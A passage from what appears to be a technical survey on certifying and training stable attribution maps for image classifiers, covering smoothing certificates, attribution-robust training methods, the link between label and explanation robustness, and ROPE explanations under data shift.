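| 12.2 (an attack that moves every value by 8 levels) | 8 levels | Impossible | All of them |

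The attack in the last row is about 120 times as long as a radius of 0.10. Even rounding every value to the nearest level when saving a resized image moves the image by about 0.44, more than four times the radius.

A radius also depends on the pixel scale. Levine and colleagues state that their ImageNet radius is for pixel values from 0 to 1, but they measure their CIFAR-10 attacks in standard deviations of pixel intensity. A length of 1 in those units is about 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale. Anani and colleagues do not state a scale. If they added the noise after the usual standardisation of ImageNet images, their radius of 0.10 would be about 0.023 in the table's units.

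Extra computation does little to enlarge the radius. In the pixel-level method, R = σΦ⁻¹(τ), so with σ fixed at 0.15, a radius of 0.35 requires a threshold τ of 0.99. Even if all the noisy copies agree, a pixel needs about 690 of them to pass that threshold. A radius of 1 would take roughly 500 billion copies. The practical alternative is to increase the noise, which leaves more pixels undecided and makes the network less accurate.

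Certificates with small radii are still useful for comparing attribution methods under identical conditions, which is mostly how Anani and colleagues use them. But they do not rule out the attacks that motivated this research.

### ℓ∞ attacks in high dimensions

Noise with σ = 0.15 moves a colour image of this size by a length of about 58, nearly five times as far as the 8-level attack. But the noise points in a random direction, so its standard deviation along the attack's fixed direction is only 0.15, and the attack is 81 times as long as that. A function that measures the image along this direction would therefore detect the attack almost every time, despite the noise.

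The problem grows with the number of pixels. If an attacker raises each of n values by ε, their average rises by ε, while the noise in the average has a standard deviation of only σ/√n. This is true of any independent noise with standard deviation σ, so replacing the Gaussian with a flatter distribution does not solve the problem. This kind of smoothing can therefore cover ℓ∞ changes only up to the order of σ/√n. Wang and Kong mention the ℓ∞ certificates that Yang and colleagues derived for labels in 2020, and note that the radius becomes small when the data have many dimensions.

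The same limit applies to attributions. For example, a network might divide the values of an image into two equal groups, A and B, and output the larger of the two sums. Its gradient map is 1 on every value in the winning group and 0 on the rest. Suppose A wins in 90 per cent of noisy copies, with σ = 0.15. Lowering every value in A by about an eighth of a grey level, and raising every value in B by the same amount, makes the two groups equally likely to win. A slightly larger change reverses the ranking of the whole smoothed map. A method that uses only the averaged scores cannot certify a larger ℓ∞ change than this, because this network could have produced those scores.

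An ordinary network is unlikely to be this fragile, and a method that uses the network's structure, as Gu and colleagues' layer-by-layer bounds do, might prove a stronger guarantee.

### Which function the map describes

In its original form, SmoothGrad is the exact gradient map of a smoothed model. Let f be the class score and f̄(x) = E[f(x + ε)] its average over Gaussian noise. Moving x slightly moves every noisy copy by the same amount, so

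∇f̄(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)].

The gradient of the smoothed score is therefore the same as SmoothGrad. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, use this equivalence to recommend SmoothGrad as a way to learn about a network's decision boundary with little computation. SmoothGrad gives the gradient of a deployed model if that model outputs the average score over noisy copies of the input, but if the original network is deployed, SmoothGrad explains the smoothed version instead.

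The equivalence holds only if the gradients keep their signs when they are averaged. Levine and colleagues take absolute values in each noisy copy before averaging, whereas SmoothGrad averages first. For the score |x₁| at x₁ = 0, the derivative is 1 in half of the copies and −1 in the rest. The signed average is 0, which is the slope of the smoothed score there, but the average of the absolute values is 1.

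Sparsification can also produce a ranking that is wrong for both models. Consider f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 10c(x₂), where c(x₂) equals x₂ between −0.05 and 0.05 and is constant outside that range. At the point (0, 0), with σ = 0.1 and the higher-scoring of the two features set to 1 in each copy, the maps are:

| Map | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the original function | 1 | 10 |
| Gradient of the smoothed function | 1 | 3.8 |
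| Sparsified SmoothGrad | 0.62 | 0.38 |

Feature x₂ stays in the steep range in only 38 per cent of the copies, and x₁ ranks above it in the rest. Sparsified SmoothGrad therefore ranks x₁ first, although x₂ has the larger gradient in both functions. With exact scores, the certificate guarantees this ranking against every perturbation of length up to 0.03.

The certificate is correct, since x₁ does rank first more reliably. But a separate test is needed to establish whether the highlighted features matter to the deployed network.

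### The label can still change

Levine and colleagues define worst-case overlap over every image in the ℓ2 ball, including images that the network labels differently. A perturbation could change the prediction from "truck" to "bus" and leave the top pixels almost the same, and the certificate would still hold. A user who saw that the map had barely changed might wrongly conclude that the prediction was equally stable.

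The predicted label can also differ among the noisy copies. Levine and colleagues define the saliency map by the gradient of the highest class score, and the highest-scoring class may vary from copy to copy. Some of the averaged maps may therefore explain incorrect predictions, especially with a standard pre-trained network like theirs, which is likely to make more mistakes under noise.

A label certificate can use the same noisy copies. If the winning label provably has at least 90 per cent of the vote and σ = 0.15, the formula of Cohen and colleagues gives a label radius of about 0.19. The label and the certified pixels would then both be guaranteed within a radius of 0.10. If each certificate has a 0.1 per cent chance of error, the chance that either is wrong is at most 0.2 per cent. But the label guarantee covers only the majority vote, so the user has to deploy the vote instead of the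 original network, which means more computation and often lower accuracy.

### Cost and confidence

Levine and colleagues compute 8,192 gradient maps per image for a certificate that holds with 95 per cent probability. Across their 64 ImageNet images, that allows for about three false certificates on average, although the true number is probably lower because the sampling bound is conservative. Raising the probability to 99.9 per cent with the same margin for sampling error takes only a quarter more gradient maps.

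The pixel-level method uses 100 copies and a failure probability of 0.001. If that probability applied to each pixel separately, it would allow about 50 false labels in a map of 50,176 pixels. If the 0.001 is instead divided equally among all the pixels, so that the whole map is correct with 99.9 per cent probability, each pixel needs 96 matching copies rather than 89 when τ = 0.75.

Wang and Kong use 100,000 samples by default and report about 15 seconds per ImageNet image. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds for about 100,000 forward passes, without computing any gradients, so Wang and Kong's ImageNet certificates probably used fewer samples than the default. Either way, these runtimes are manageable for an audit of a few hundred images but hard to justify for every prediction in a busy system.

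### Stability and faithfulness

A stable map can hide a real change in how a network reaches its answer. Suppose a network detects pneumonia from the larger of two signals, a shadow in the lung and a hospital marker in the corner of the X-ray. When the signals are nearly equal, a tiny change to the image can switch the network from the lung to the marker. The plain gradient map switches too, and is correct both times. A smoothed map gives the two regions similar scores before and after, so it is stable but does not show the switch. But it shows the marker in both images, while the plain map of the first image shows only the lung. Which map is more useful depends on whether the user wants to understand the network's behaviour on this exact image or on very similar images.

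Under a test by Wiegreffe and colleagues, described in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), an explanation can be too stable. The test applies to models that predict a label and also write an explanation of it. The researchers add increasing amounts of noise to the input and check whether the labels and explanations become unstable at similar noise levels. If only one becomes unstable, the explanation is probably not tied to the prediction. An attribution map fails this kind of test if an attack changes the map but not the label, or if the map stays the same while noise changes the label. Passing is necessary but not sufficient to show that the explanation is tied to the prediction, since the two could deteriorate together for unrelated reasons.

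*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robustness should help to identify faithful interpretations, because without it several interpretations of the same behaviour can coexist, each revealing something different. It accepts that the strength of this link may depend on how researchers measure faithfulness.

Wang and colleagues give a more specific argument for gradient maps. For a linear classifier, they regard the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary as the only faithful explanation. In a ReLU network, the gradient at x may instead be perpendicular to the extension of some distant piece of the boundary, which has no effect near x. They show that if the gradient map g changes by at most λ per unit of distance, then

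‖n − g(x)‖ ≤ λ‖x − x′‖,

where x′ is the nearest point on the boundary and n is the perpendicular direction there. If λ is 0.5 and the boundary is 0.2 away, the map differs from n by at most 0.1. A constant map cannot exploit this result, because g has to be the network's own gradient. The stability also has to extend all the way to the boundary, which may be much further away than 0.03 or 0.10. And the certificates for sparsified maps do not bound λ, so the result does not apply to them.

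Experiments suggest that robustness does not reliably make an attribution map faithful. The most direct evidence comes from Anani and colleagues, who found that some highly certified maps located objects no better than chance. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) provides only indirect evidence, because it measured the robustness of predictions, not of maps. It found that, in networks trained to avoid shortcuts, the Sufficiency training method could make predictions more robust to changes in the shortcut while making explanations less faithful.

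### Guaranteeing that the selected features fix the prediction

A different kind of certificate tests the explanation against the model's behaviour. In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) start with a set of selected features, such as the quarter of an image's patches with the highest SHAP scores. They call the set stable if the prediction from those features alone stays the same when any of the others become visible. In one example, a vision transformer classified the selected patches as a goldfish, but adding one more patch changed the prediction to an axolotl.

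Checking stability directly is impractical because, with 16 of 64 patches selected, there are 2⁴⁸ (about 280 trillion) subsets of the other 48 that could be added. Xue and colleagues therefore certify two weaker properties. Incremental stability with radius r means that adding up to r features to the selected ones cannot change the prediction. Decremental stability with radius r means that removing up to r unselected features from the full image cannot change the prediction.

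Their method, multiplicative smoothing, hides features at random instead of adding Gaussian noise. It keeps each feature with probability λ, sets the others to zero, runs the network, and averages the class probabilities over many such masks. Adding one feature to the input can affect the result only in the masks that keep it, so no class probability can change by more than λ. Adding r features can change each probability by at most rλ. The leading class could lose that much while the runner-up gains it, which gives a certified radius of

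r = (g_A − g_B) / (2λ),

where g_A and g_B are the two highest averaged class probabilities. If they are 0.8 and 0.1, the formula gives 1.4 for λ = ¼ and 2.8 for λ = ⅛, which certify one and two added patches. Additive noise would not work in the same way, because it can turn the zeros of a mask into small non-zero values and leak information about the hidden features.

The proof holds even if the masks do not keep or hide features independently, and Xue and colleagues use this to remove sampling error. They give each feature a fixed offset and derive every mask from a single random number, shared by all features, that can take 64 values. This gives only 64 different masks, and with λ = ¼ each feature appears in exactly 16 of them. Running the network on all 64 gives the exact average, so the guarantee holds with certainty.

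The certified radius r is small, however. The gap g_A − g_B cannot exceed 1, so r is at most 1/(2λ), which is two patches for λ = ¼ and four for λ = ⅛. Searches for damaging additions or removals on 250 images suggested that the real radius often covered up to half the image. Stronger smoothing also reduced accuracy, more for ResNet-50 than for the transformers, even though the researchers had fine-tuned all the networks on masked inputs. As with Gaussian smoothing, the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original.

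#### Soft stability

The soft-stability certificate in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* applies to the original network and allows some added features to change the prediction. It estimates the stability rate, which is the share of additions of up to r features that preserve the prediction. The paper also has a test for the stricter property that no such addition changes the prediction. If the prediction stays the same in all of 299 random draws, then with 95 per cent confidence at most 1 per cent of the possible additions change it.

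The experiments divide an image into 196 patches and select 49, which leaves about 530,000 ways to add up to three of the others. Up to 1 per cent of these, or 5,300 additions, could change the prediction without contradicting the test. The danger depends on which patches cause the change. If one particular patch always changes the prediction, it appears in 2 per cent of the possible additions, and 299 draws would almost certainly find it. If the change requires a particular pair of patches, only 0.03 per cent of the additions contain both, and the test would miss the pair about 92 per cent of the time. Soft stability therefore describes typical behaviour well but gives much weaker protection against someone who chooses the additions deliberately.

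In return, it gives useful estimates for much larger additions, up to 100 of the 196 patches. On the vision models, LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, followed by the gradient-based methods, and all beat a random selection. The differences were much smaller on RoBERTa, a language model.

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* explains why mild smoothing (λ of at least 0.5) tends to raise the stability rate. A class score on masked inputs is a sum of contributions from sets of features, and each contribution counts only when its whole set is visible. Smoothing multiplies a contribution by λ for every feature in its set. At λ = 0.5, the contribution of a set of three falls to an eighth, so adding features is less likely to cause a sudden change. Under the paper's theorem, a lower bound of 0.6 on the stability rate would rise to 0.8 at this λ if the distance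 to the decision boundary stayed fixed, but smoothing can reduce that distance as well.

Stability under added features is closer to faithfulness than top-K overlap is, because it depends on how the model responds to the selected features. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) divides measures of faithfulness into those that check for important features the explanation missed, those that check for unimportant features it included, and those that do both. Stability mainly checks for missed features. A selection of the whole image is always stable, as Xue and colleagues point out, so a stability result means little without the size of the selection.

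A stability certificate also does not protect against an attribution attack. In a photograph of two dogs, the patches covering either dog might be enough to keep the prediction at "dog", whatever other patches are revealed. An attacker could then move the explanation from one dog to the other, and both explanations would be stable.

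## Training networks for stable attributions or for stable predictions

Smoothing usually starts from a trained network. Researchers have also changed the training itself, either to keep the network's attribution maps stable when the input changes slightly or to keep its predicted labels stable, as ordinary adversarial training does. Both kinds of training use perturbed images and gradients, but success at one does not guarantee success at the other.

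### Training on the maps

The most direct approach adds a penalty for unstable maps to the usual training loss. In an appendix, Levine and colleagues train a network to minimise the average over the training data of

ℓ(x, y) + λ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖₂²,

where ℓ is the classification loss for image x with label y, g is the plain gradient map, and x̃ is a perturbed copy of x. The weight λ sets how much stability counts. After each batch, an attack on the current network finds new perturbations that change the maps as much as possible, and the next update makes the two maps more alike.

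They tested this on MNIST with a small network of two convolutional layers, using softplus units so that the attack could use the gradient of the map. The attack could move an image by an ℓ2 distance of up to 10 standard deviations of pixel intensity. That is about 3.1 for pixel values between 0 and 1, or a third of the ℓ2 norm of a typical MNIST image. K was a quarter of the pixels, as in their CIFAR-10 experiment.

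Under this attack, the top-K overlap was 57.3 per cent for an ordinary network, 58.5 per cent for one adversarially trained on labels, and above 80 per cent for one trained on its maps. Even a very large λ reduced classification accuracy only slightly, and the maps of unperturbed digits became clearer. However, the network trained on its maps has no certificate, unlike Sparsified SmoothGrad.

The comparison shows that label training can leave maps almost as fragile as before, but it covers only one small architecture and one dataset. It also favours the third network, which was trained against the same attack used in the test. The label training used another group's procedure with its default settings, so it may have prepared the network for smaller changes than the test allowed.

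### Robust Attribution Regularization

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, explain how the two goals are related. They use Integrated Gradients to divide the change in the loss between an image x and a perturbed image x′ among the pixels. Their training objective is the average of

ℓ(x, y) + λ · max s(IG(x, x′)) over all x′ within ε of x,

where IG(x, x′) lists each pixel's contribution to the change in the loss, and s measures the size of that list.

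If s adds up the contributions, the result is the total change in the loss, ℓ(x′, y) − ℓ(x, y). With λ = 1, the objective becomes the maximum of ℓ(x′, y), which is the standard objective for adversarial training on labels. Label training is therefore a special case, but a weak one, because contributions can cancel. If one pixel contributes +3 and another −3, their sum is 0 and label training does not penalise them. An ℓ1 penalty would discourage them, because their ℓ1 norm is 6.

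For a one-layer classifier, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation moves every pixel in whichever direction raises the loss. The contributions therefore all have the same sign, so none cancel and their sum equals their ℓ1 norm. Chen, Wu and colleagues prove that the attribution and prediction objectives coincide in this case for the usual loss functions. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) makes a similar connection for a later training method, treating attribution robustness as an extension of the objective for robust predictions.

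Chen, Wu and colleagues tested two versions. IG-NORM uses the ℓ1 norm as s, while IG-SUM-NORM adds the ℓ1 norm, multiplied by an adjustable weight β, to the label-training objective. They attacked Integrated Gradients maps with the method of Ghorbani and colleagues, and counted only test images that the network classified correctly. The table gives the top-K overlap in per cent, with adversarial accuracy in brackets. K was 1,000 for the flower photographs and 100 for the other datasets.

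| Dataset | Ordinary training | Label training | IG-NORM | IG-SUM-NORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46.6 (0.0) | 62.6 (92.5) | 71.4 (81.4) | 72.5 (88.2) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 39.0 (0.0) | 46.1 (73.0) | 59.2 (66.0) | 72.1 (70.3) |
| Traffic signs | 54.2 (21.1) | 68.9 (83.2) | 74.8 (75.2) | 74.0 (77.1) |
| Flowers | 8.1 (0.0) | 55.9 (41.9) | 64.7 (24.3) | 66.3 (47.1) |

Label training increased the overlap on all four datasets, including by 16 points on MNIST, where Levine and colleagues found a gain of about one point. On every dataset, IG-NORM, which trains on attributions, had a higher overlap than label training but a lower adversarial accuracy, so its maps were more stable and its labels less stable. Kendall's rank correlation was less consistent, with label training slightly ahead of IG-NORM on Fashion-MNIST and the flowers.

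IG-SUM-NORM reduced accuracy on unperturbed images by 1 to 5 points. Neither version fully achieved its objective. When IG-NORM training on MNIST stopped, the classification loss was about 1, but the attribution term was still between 10 and 20. Chen, Wu and colleagues suggest that the second derivatives in the calculation make training unstable in deep networks, or that the architecture is unsuitable.

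### Saliency-based Adversarial Training

Mangla and colleagues instead use saliency maps to make predictions robust. Adversarial training usually finds its perturbations by projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several steps that increase the loss and clips the result to the allowed range. Each step needs another backward pass through the network, so training is slow. When Mangla and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 this way on CIFAR-10, the perturbations looked random at first but later concentrated on pixels that distinguish the class. This suggested that a ready-made saliency map could replace some of the computation.

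#### Why the negative saliency map is a direction of attack

Let S(x) be the score of the true class and T(x) the score of a rival. Close to x, a network is approximately linear, so a small perturbation e changes S by about e·∇S(x) and T by about e·∇T(x). The rival overtakes the true class when

e · (∇T(x) − ∇S(x)) > S(x) − T(x).

The shortest e that satisfies this points in the direction ∇T(x) − ∇S(x). With two classes, the rival's score can be written as T = −S, so the direction becomes −2∇S(x), which is the saliency map of the true class with its sign reversed. For perturbations limited by the ℓ∞ norm, the most damaging one moves every pixel by the full ε, which gives −ε · sign(∇S(x)).

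With more than two classes, an attacker would have to find the nearest rival class. Mangla and colleagues skip this search by using −∇S(x) anyway, and argue that this is reasonable if every rival is equally likely to be the nearest. Averaging the direction over all the rivals gives a multiple of −∇S(x) if the gradients of all the class scores add up to zero, but ordinary training does not ensure this. Adding the same function to every class score would change ∇S without changing any predictions, so the true class's map alone cannot determine the best direction.

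The approximation still works to some extent. Subtracting ε · sign(∇S(x)) from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images lowered the accuracy of both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

#### From random noise to saliency

Saliency-based Adversarial Training (SAT) imitates the shift from random to class-specific perturbations. At time t, entry i of the perturbation is

- +1 or −1 at random, with probability αᵗ
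- −sᵢ, the negative of the saliency score, with probability 1 − αᵗ.

The method multiplies the perturbation by 8/255, adds it to the image and trains on the result. Mangla and colleagues set α to 0.6^(1/10), or about 0.95. If t counts passes through the training data, 60 per cent of the entries are random after 10 passes and about 8 per cent after 50. Without the random phase, each image would get the same perturbation every time, so the network would in effect learn from a shifted copy of the dataset. A network trained this way was less robust.

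The saliency scores can come from a second network, called the teacher, or from annotations. Tiny ImageNet provides bounding boxes around its objects, and Flower-17 provides segmentation masks. SAT sets s to 1 inside the box or mask and −1 outside, which avoids computing a saliency map. After the random phase, however, using these scores simply makes the object 8 levels darker and the background 8 levels brighter. The derivation relies on knowing whether raising or lowering a particular pixel would hurt the classifier, but a box or mask only gives the object's location.

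The maps for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 came from ordinary and adversarially trained teachers. Mangla and colleagues used either detailed Guided Backpropagation maps or boxes from a variant of Grad-CAM. They also combined SAT with PGD training and with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against consistency under attack. In the combined training, each image randomly receives either a saliency perturbation or one computed by the other method.

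#### Adversarial accuracy

The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly under a five-step PGD attack, averaged over five training runs. The CIFAR-10 figures with saliency are the best among several choices of teacher and map.

| Training | CIFAR-10, attack of 4/255 | Flower-17, attack of 3/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.28 | 34.2 |
| Ordinary with random noise | 2.56 | 36.2 |
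| SAT alone | 3.69 | 38.9 |
| PGD | 61.18 | 70.3 |
| PGD with random noise | 55.04 | 72.7 |
| PGD with SAT | 62.68 | 75.0 |
| TRADES | 47.03 | 73.7 |
| TRADES with random noise | 60.05 | 74.0 |
| TRADES with SAT | 63.46 | 77.2 |

SAT alone cannot replace adversarial training. With a single map per image, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 stayed below 5 per cent, and choosing at random between maps from two different teachers raised the best result to 8.64 per cent. Its benefits are clearer when it is added to PGD training. All six combinations tested on CIFAR-10 beat PGD alone, by 0.1 to 1.5 points, and the gain on Flower-17 was nearly 5 points. When the maps were already available, the combined training took about 50 to 70 per cent as long as PGD training.

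Random noise accounts for much of the improvement in some of these comparisons. On CIFAR-10, noise raised the accuracy of TRADES by 13 points, and SAT added only about 3 more. On Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, noise raised the accuracy of ordinary training from 1.0 to 9.5 per cent, while SAT reached 9.8 per cent. Under a stronger 20-step attack on CIFAR-100 at 1/255, noise reached 36.4 per cent, while SAT using Guided Backpropagation maps from an adversarially trained teacher reached 34.8 per cent.

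SAT's accuracy depends heavily on the quality of the map. With Guided Backpropagation maps from an ordinary ResNet-10, its CIFAR-10 accuracy at 1/255 was 10.9 per cent, compared with 47.7 per cent for a network with no defence. Maps from an adversarially trained ResNet-10 raised it to 63.3 per cent. On CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad maps were the best of those tested, with 21.2 per cent at 2/255, compared with 13.5 per cent for noise. But the best results relied on an adversarially trained teacher, so adversarial training was still needed, and the student may have gained some of the teacher's robustness through the maps.

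All these figures concern predictions. Mangla and colleagues distinguish their aim from that of Robust Attribution Regularization and never measure how much an attribution changes under attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) nevertheless lists Mangla and colleagues' paper among defences against fragile attributions. That would be justified only if making predictions robust also makes attributions robust.

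### Whether robust predictions bring robust attributions

Adversarially trained networks often have clearer saliency maps, but clarity is different from stability. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, measure how closely a map resembles its image by the alignment

|x · ∇S(x)| / ‖∇S(x)‖,

where S is the score of the predicted class. For a linear classifier with two classes and score w·x, this is exactly the distance from x to the decision boundary. Take the image x = (3, 4). If w = (1, 0), the boundary is 3 away and the map looks little like the image. If w = (0.6, 0.8), the boundary is 5 away and the map is proportional to the image. The second classifier has more robust predictions and a more recognisable map, but neither map can change at all, because both classifiers are linear.

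Etmann and colleagues trained networks with penalties of different strengths on the input gradient. Chen, Wu and colleagues show that such a penalty also crudely approximates their own attribution objective. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose with the median robustness of the predictions, while on MNIST it eventually levelled off. For individual ImageNet images, the two were not visibly correlated. The results help to explain why robust networks have maps people find easier to read, but they provide little evidence about whether an attacker can change those maps.

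Wang and colleagues define prediction robustness and attribution robustness separately, though they cite earlier work that found a close correspondence between them. Their own measurements are nearer to a test of stability, comparing each image's gradient map with the map at the nearest point they could find on the decision boundary. On ImageNet, the average ℓ2 distance between the two maps was 8.48 for an ordinary network and between 0.41 and 2.25 for three adversarially trained ones. The drop is more impressive because the boundary is normally further away in a robust network. However, the ℓ2 distance also falls if all the gradients become smaller, which would not change the ranking of the pixels.

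#### Newer measurements

Mehrpanah and colleagues avoid this problem by scaling every map to length 1. Their sensitivity score is the largest distance between the original and perturbed maps that an attack finds, minus a penalty for any change in the network's outputs. For a ResNet-50 trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, adversarial training on labels reduced the score from 0.61 to 0.21. If we ignore the penalty, the angle between the maps fell from about 36 to 12 degrees. The scores varied widely between images, but the improvement was statistically significant.

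Methods that reduce curvature did better still. A penalty on the input gradient gave a sensitivity of 0.11, and a large learning rate gave 0.10. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature c, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηc. If c is greater than 2/η, the distance grows, so training with a larger learning rate can settle only where the loss is less curved as a function of the weights. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove, under several idealised assumptions, that this also reduces the loss's curvature as a function of the input. The large learning rate raised accuracy from 77 to 83 per cent and added almost no computation. Mehrpanah and colleagues have not yet tested it on the full ImageNet or on pre-trained networks.

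Another of their results shows that stability alone is a poor target. Replacing the ReLU units with softplus after training reduced the sensitivity to 0.00, but accuracy fell to 10 per cent, no better than guessing. Dombrowski and colleagues avoid this loss of accuracy by using the softplus network only to draw the attribution map.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) make the main recent argument against a link in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?* They added a term to adversarial training that either rewarded or penalised changes in the attribution map under random noise. Across three versions of the training, the adversarial accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 stayed between 29 and 30 per cent, while their measure of explanation robustness ranged from 8 to 36 (in units of 10⁻⁷). Adversarial accuracy therefore does not determine how stable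 a network's maps are.

Their measure is hard to interpret as robustness, though. The attack pushes the map of one image towards that of another, and the score is the squared distance that remains. A network that gave every image the same map would score zero, the worst possible result, because the map would match its target before the attack began. This may be why the networks trained for stable maps scored as the least robust. Chen, Huang and colleagues suggest that the differences in score come mainly from how far apart the maps are before the attack.

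Dividing the distance after the attack by the starting distance corrects for much of this. The table shows the ratio as a percentage for ordinary networks and for networks adversarially trained on labels.

| Dataset | Small network, ordinary | Small network, label training | ResNet-18, ordinary | ResNet-18, label training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 78 | 80 | 55 | 85 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 68 | 71 | 54 | 71 |
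| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 41 | 44 | 68 |
| CIFAR-100 | 61 | 66 | 39 | 68 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66 | 71 | 47 | 75 |

On this reading, label training made the maps of ResNet-18 much harder to manipulate on all five datasets. It made little difference to the small network with three convolutional layers, and on CIFAR-10 it made that network's maps easier to manipulate. The figures may not be fully reliable, because in one case the reported adversarial accuracy (74 per cent) was higher than the ordinary accuracy (63 per cent). That should be impossible, since an attacker can always leave the image unchanged.

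The small network's MNIST result is close to what Levine and colleagues found with a network of similar size. Architecture may therefore explain part of the disagreement, although Chen, Wu and colleagues found a clear gain on MNIST. The studies also differ in the attribution method, the norm of the attack and the strength of the label training, and no experiment has varied these one at a time.

Most of the evidence suggests that label training usually makes gradient-based maps more stable, sometimes by a lot, but the MNIST comparison shows that a developer cannot assume this for a particular network. Levine and colleagues and Chen, Wu and colleagues both got more stable maps by training directly on attributions. The term that Chen, Huang and colleagues added did not improve stability on their measure, but it used random noise instead of an attack, and the measure is hard to interpret. The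 papers that measured maps under attack support a general link, but none of them tested SAT, so whether it stabilises attributions remains unknown.

#### Attention maps

The benefits may also be limited to attributions based on gradients. Transformers divide an image into patches and compute attention weights, which control how much each patch draws on the others. Some researchers use these weights as an attribution. The weights for each patch add up to 1 and can be spread evenly or concentrated on a few patches. Swapping weights of 0.55 and 0.45 changes the attribution by an ℓ2 distance of 0.14, while swapping weights of 0.9 and 0.1 changes it by 1.13.

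Mehrpanah and colleagues show that a large learning rate lets attention become more concentrated, which gives an attacker more room to change it. In their experiments, training methods that stabilised gradient maps often failed to stabilise attention maps and sometimes made them less stable. Removing the requirement that attention weights sum to 1 allowed the large learning rate to help again, but only with some activation functions. It also required training the transformer from scratch, because the pre-trained weights were no longer compatible.

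## Fitting explanations that survive a shift in the data

Lakkaraju and colleagues treat the model f as a black box and change only how they fit the simple model E that explains it. With their method, ROPE (RObust Post hoc Explanations), they aim to keep E matching f on data from a different court, school district or hospital.

Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value in the available data. The black box uses only x₂ and outputs 1 if x₂ ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. An explanation that outputs 1 if x₁ ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise agrees with the black box on all of this data, so its fidelity is 1, but it uses the wrong feature. If the two features become independent and each is positive half the time, the fidelity falls to 0.5, the same as random guessing.

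This kind of error matters because people often use explanations to judge whether a model will work in a new setting. In a case that Lakkaraju and colleagues cite, experts reading an interpretable model found that it treated asthma as a sign that a pneumonia patient was unlikely to die, a pattern that might not hold in other data. An explanation that instead named a feature correlated with asthma would have hidden the problem.

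### From a shifted dataset to shifted inputs

The usual way to fit E is to minimise its average disagreement with f on the available data. ROPE instead minimises the worst average disagreement over a set Δ of possible shifts:

minimise over E: max over δ in Δ of avgₓ ℓ(E(x + δ), f(x + δ)),

where ℓ measures the disagreement on one input. Every input moves by the same δ, so the whole dataset slides without changing shape. Finding the worst slide for each candidate E can be intractable, so Lakkaraju and colleagues move the maximum inside the average:

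minimise over E: avgₓ [ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(E(x + δ), f(x + δ)) ].

Each input now has its own worst shift. The result is never lower than before, because any shift of the whole dataset can also be applied to each input separately. This is the standard adversarial training objective, with the black box's output in place of the true label.

In the example, suppose the shared value of the two features is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a shift can change them by at most 0.2 in total. Lowering x₂ by 0.2 throughout the dataset makes the explanation based on x₁ wrong for the 10 per cent of inputs with values between 0 and 0.2. If each input can be shifted separately, an adversary can also raise x₂ for inputs between −0.2 and 0, which makes the explanation wrong for 20 per cent. An explanation based on x₂ is never wrong, so both objectives lead to the correct feature.

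Neither objective covers the case where the two features become fully independent. Sliding the dataset leaves their correlation at 1, and separate shifts can weaken it only slightly. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, shows that the average of these separate worst cases equals the worst case over all datasets made by moving each input no further than the limit (an ∞-Wasserstein ball). In all these datasets, x₁ and x₂ still differ by at most 0.2. ROPE therefore detects the wrong feature from small breaks in the correlation, without needing to simulate a complete one.

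Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Invariant Explanations*, object that ROPE considers only linear shifts. This fairly describes the first objective but is too harsh on the second, which is the one ROPE uses.

### Which shifts to allow

Users often want to know how a prediction changes when a few features change. For yes-or-no features, Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore start by letting at most s₀ of them flip. Such a set is hard to optimise over, so they replace the count with an ℓ1 limit and, for features in general, use

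Δ = {δ : ‖δ‖₁ ≤ s₀ and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ δ_max}.

With s₀ = 2 and δ_max = 1, two features could change by 1 each, or four by 0.5 each.

They state that this set includes every change of up to δ_max in at most s₀ features, but that is true only if δ_max is 1 or less. With s₀ = 2 and δ_max = 3, changing two features by 3 each gives an ℓ1 norm of 6, which is over the limit. Unless the user rescales the features first, the protection also depends on their units, since a change of 1 could mean one year of age or one previous arrest.

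Robustness to these shifts has a useful consequence. If ℓ is the absolute difference between the two outputs and the average worst-case loss is at most ε, then changing one feature by c, with |c| ≤ δ_max, has nearly the same effect on E as on f:

avgₓ | (E(x + cαᵢ) − E(x)) − (f(x + cαᵢ) − f(x)) | ≤ 2ε.

Here αᵢ is a vector with 1 for feature i and 0 elsewhere. The proof compares E with f before and after the change. Both cases are among the allowed shifts, so the average error in each is at most ε. If ε is 0.05 and f is a risk score, the effect of the change on E differs from its effect on f by at most 0.10 on average. Ordinary fidelity does not guarantee this, as the example with x₁ and x₂ shows.

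However, the proposition doesn't certify any particular explanation. It requires a proven value of ε, but ROPE only searches approximately for the worst shifts, so the loss it measures could be lower than the true worst-case loss. The bound also limits only the average error over the original data, which allows much larger errors for some people.

### Fitting linear models and rule sets

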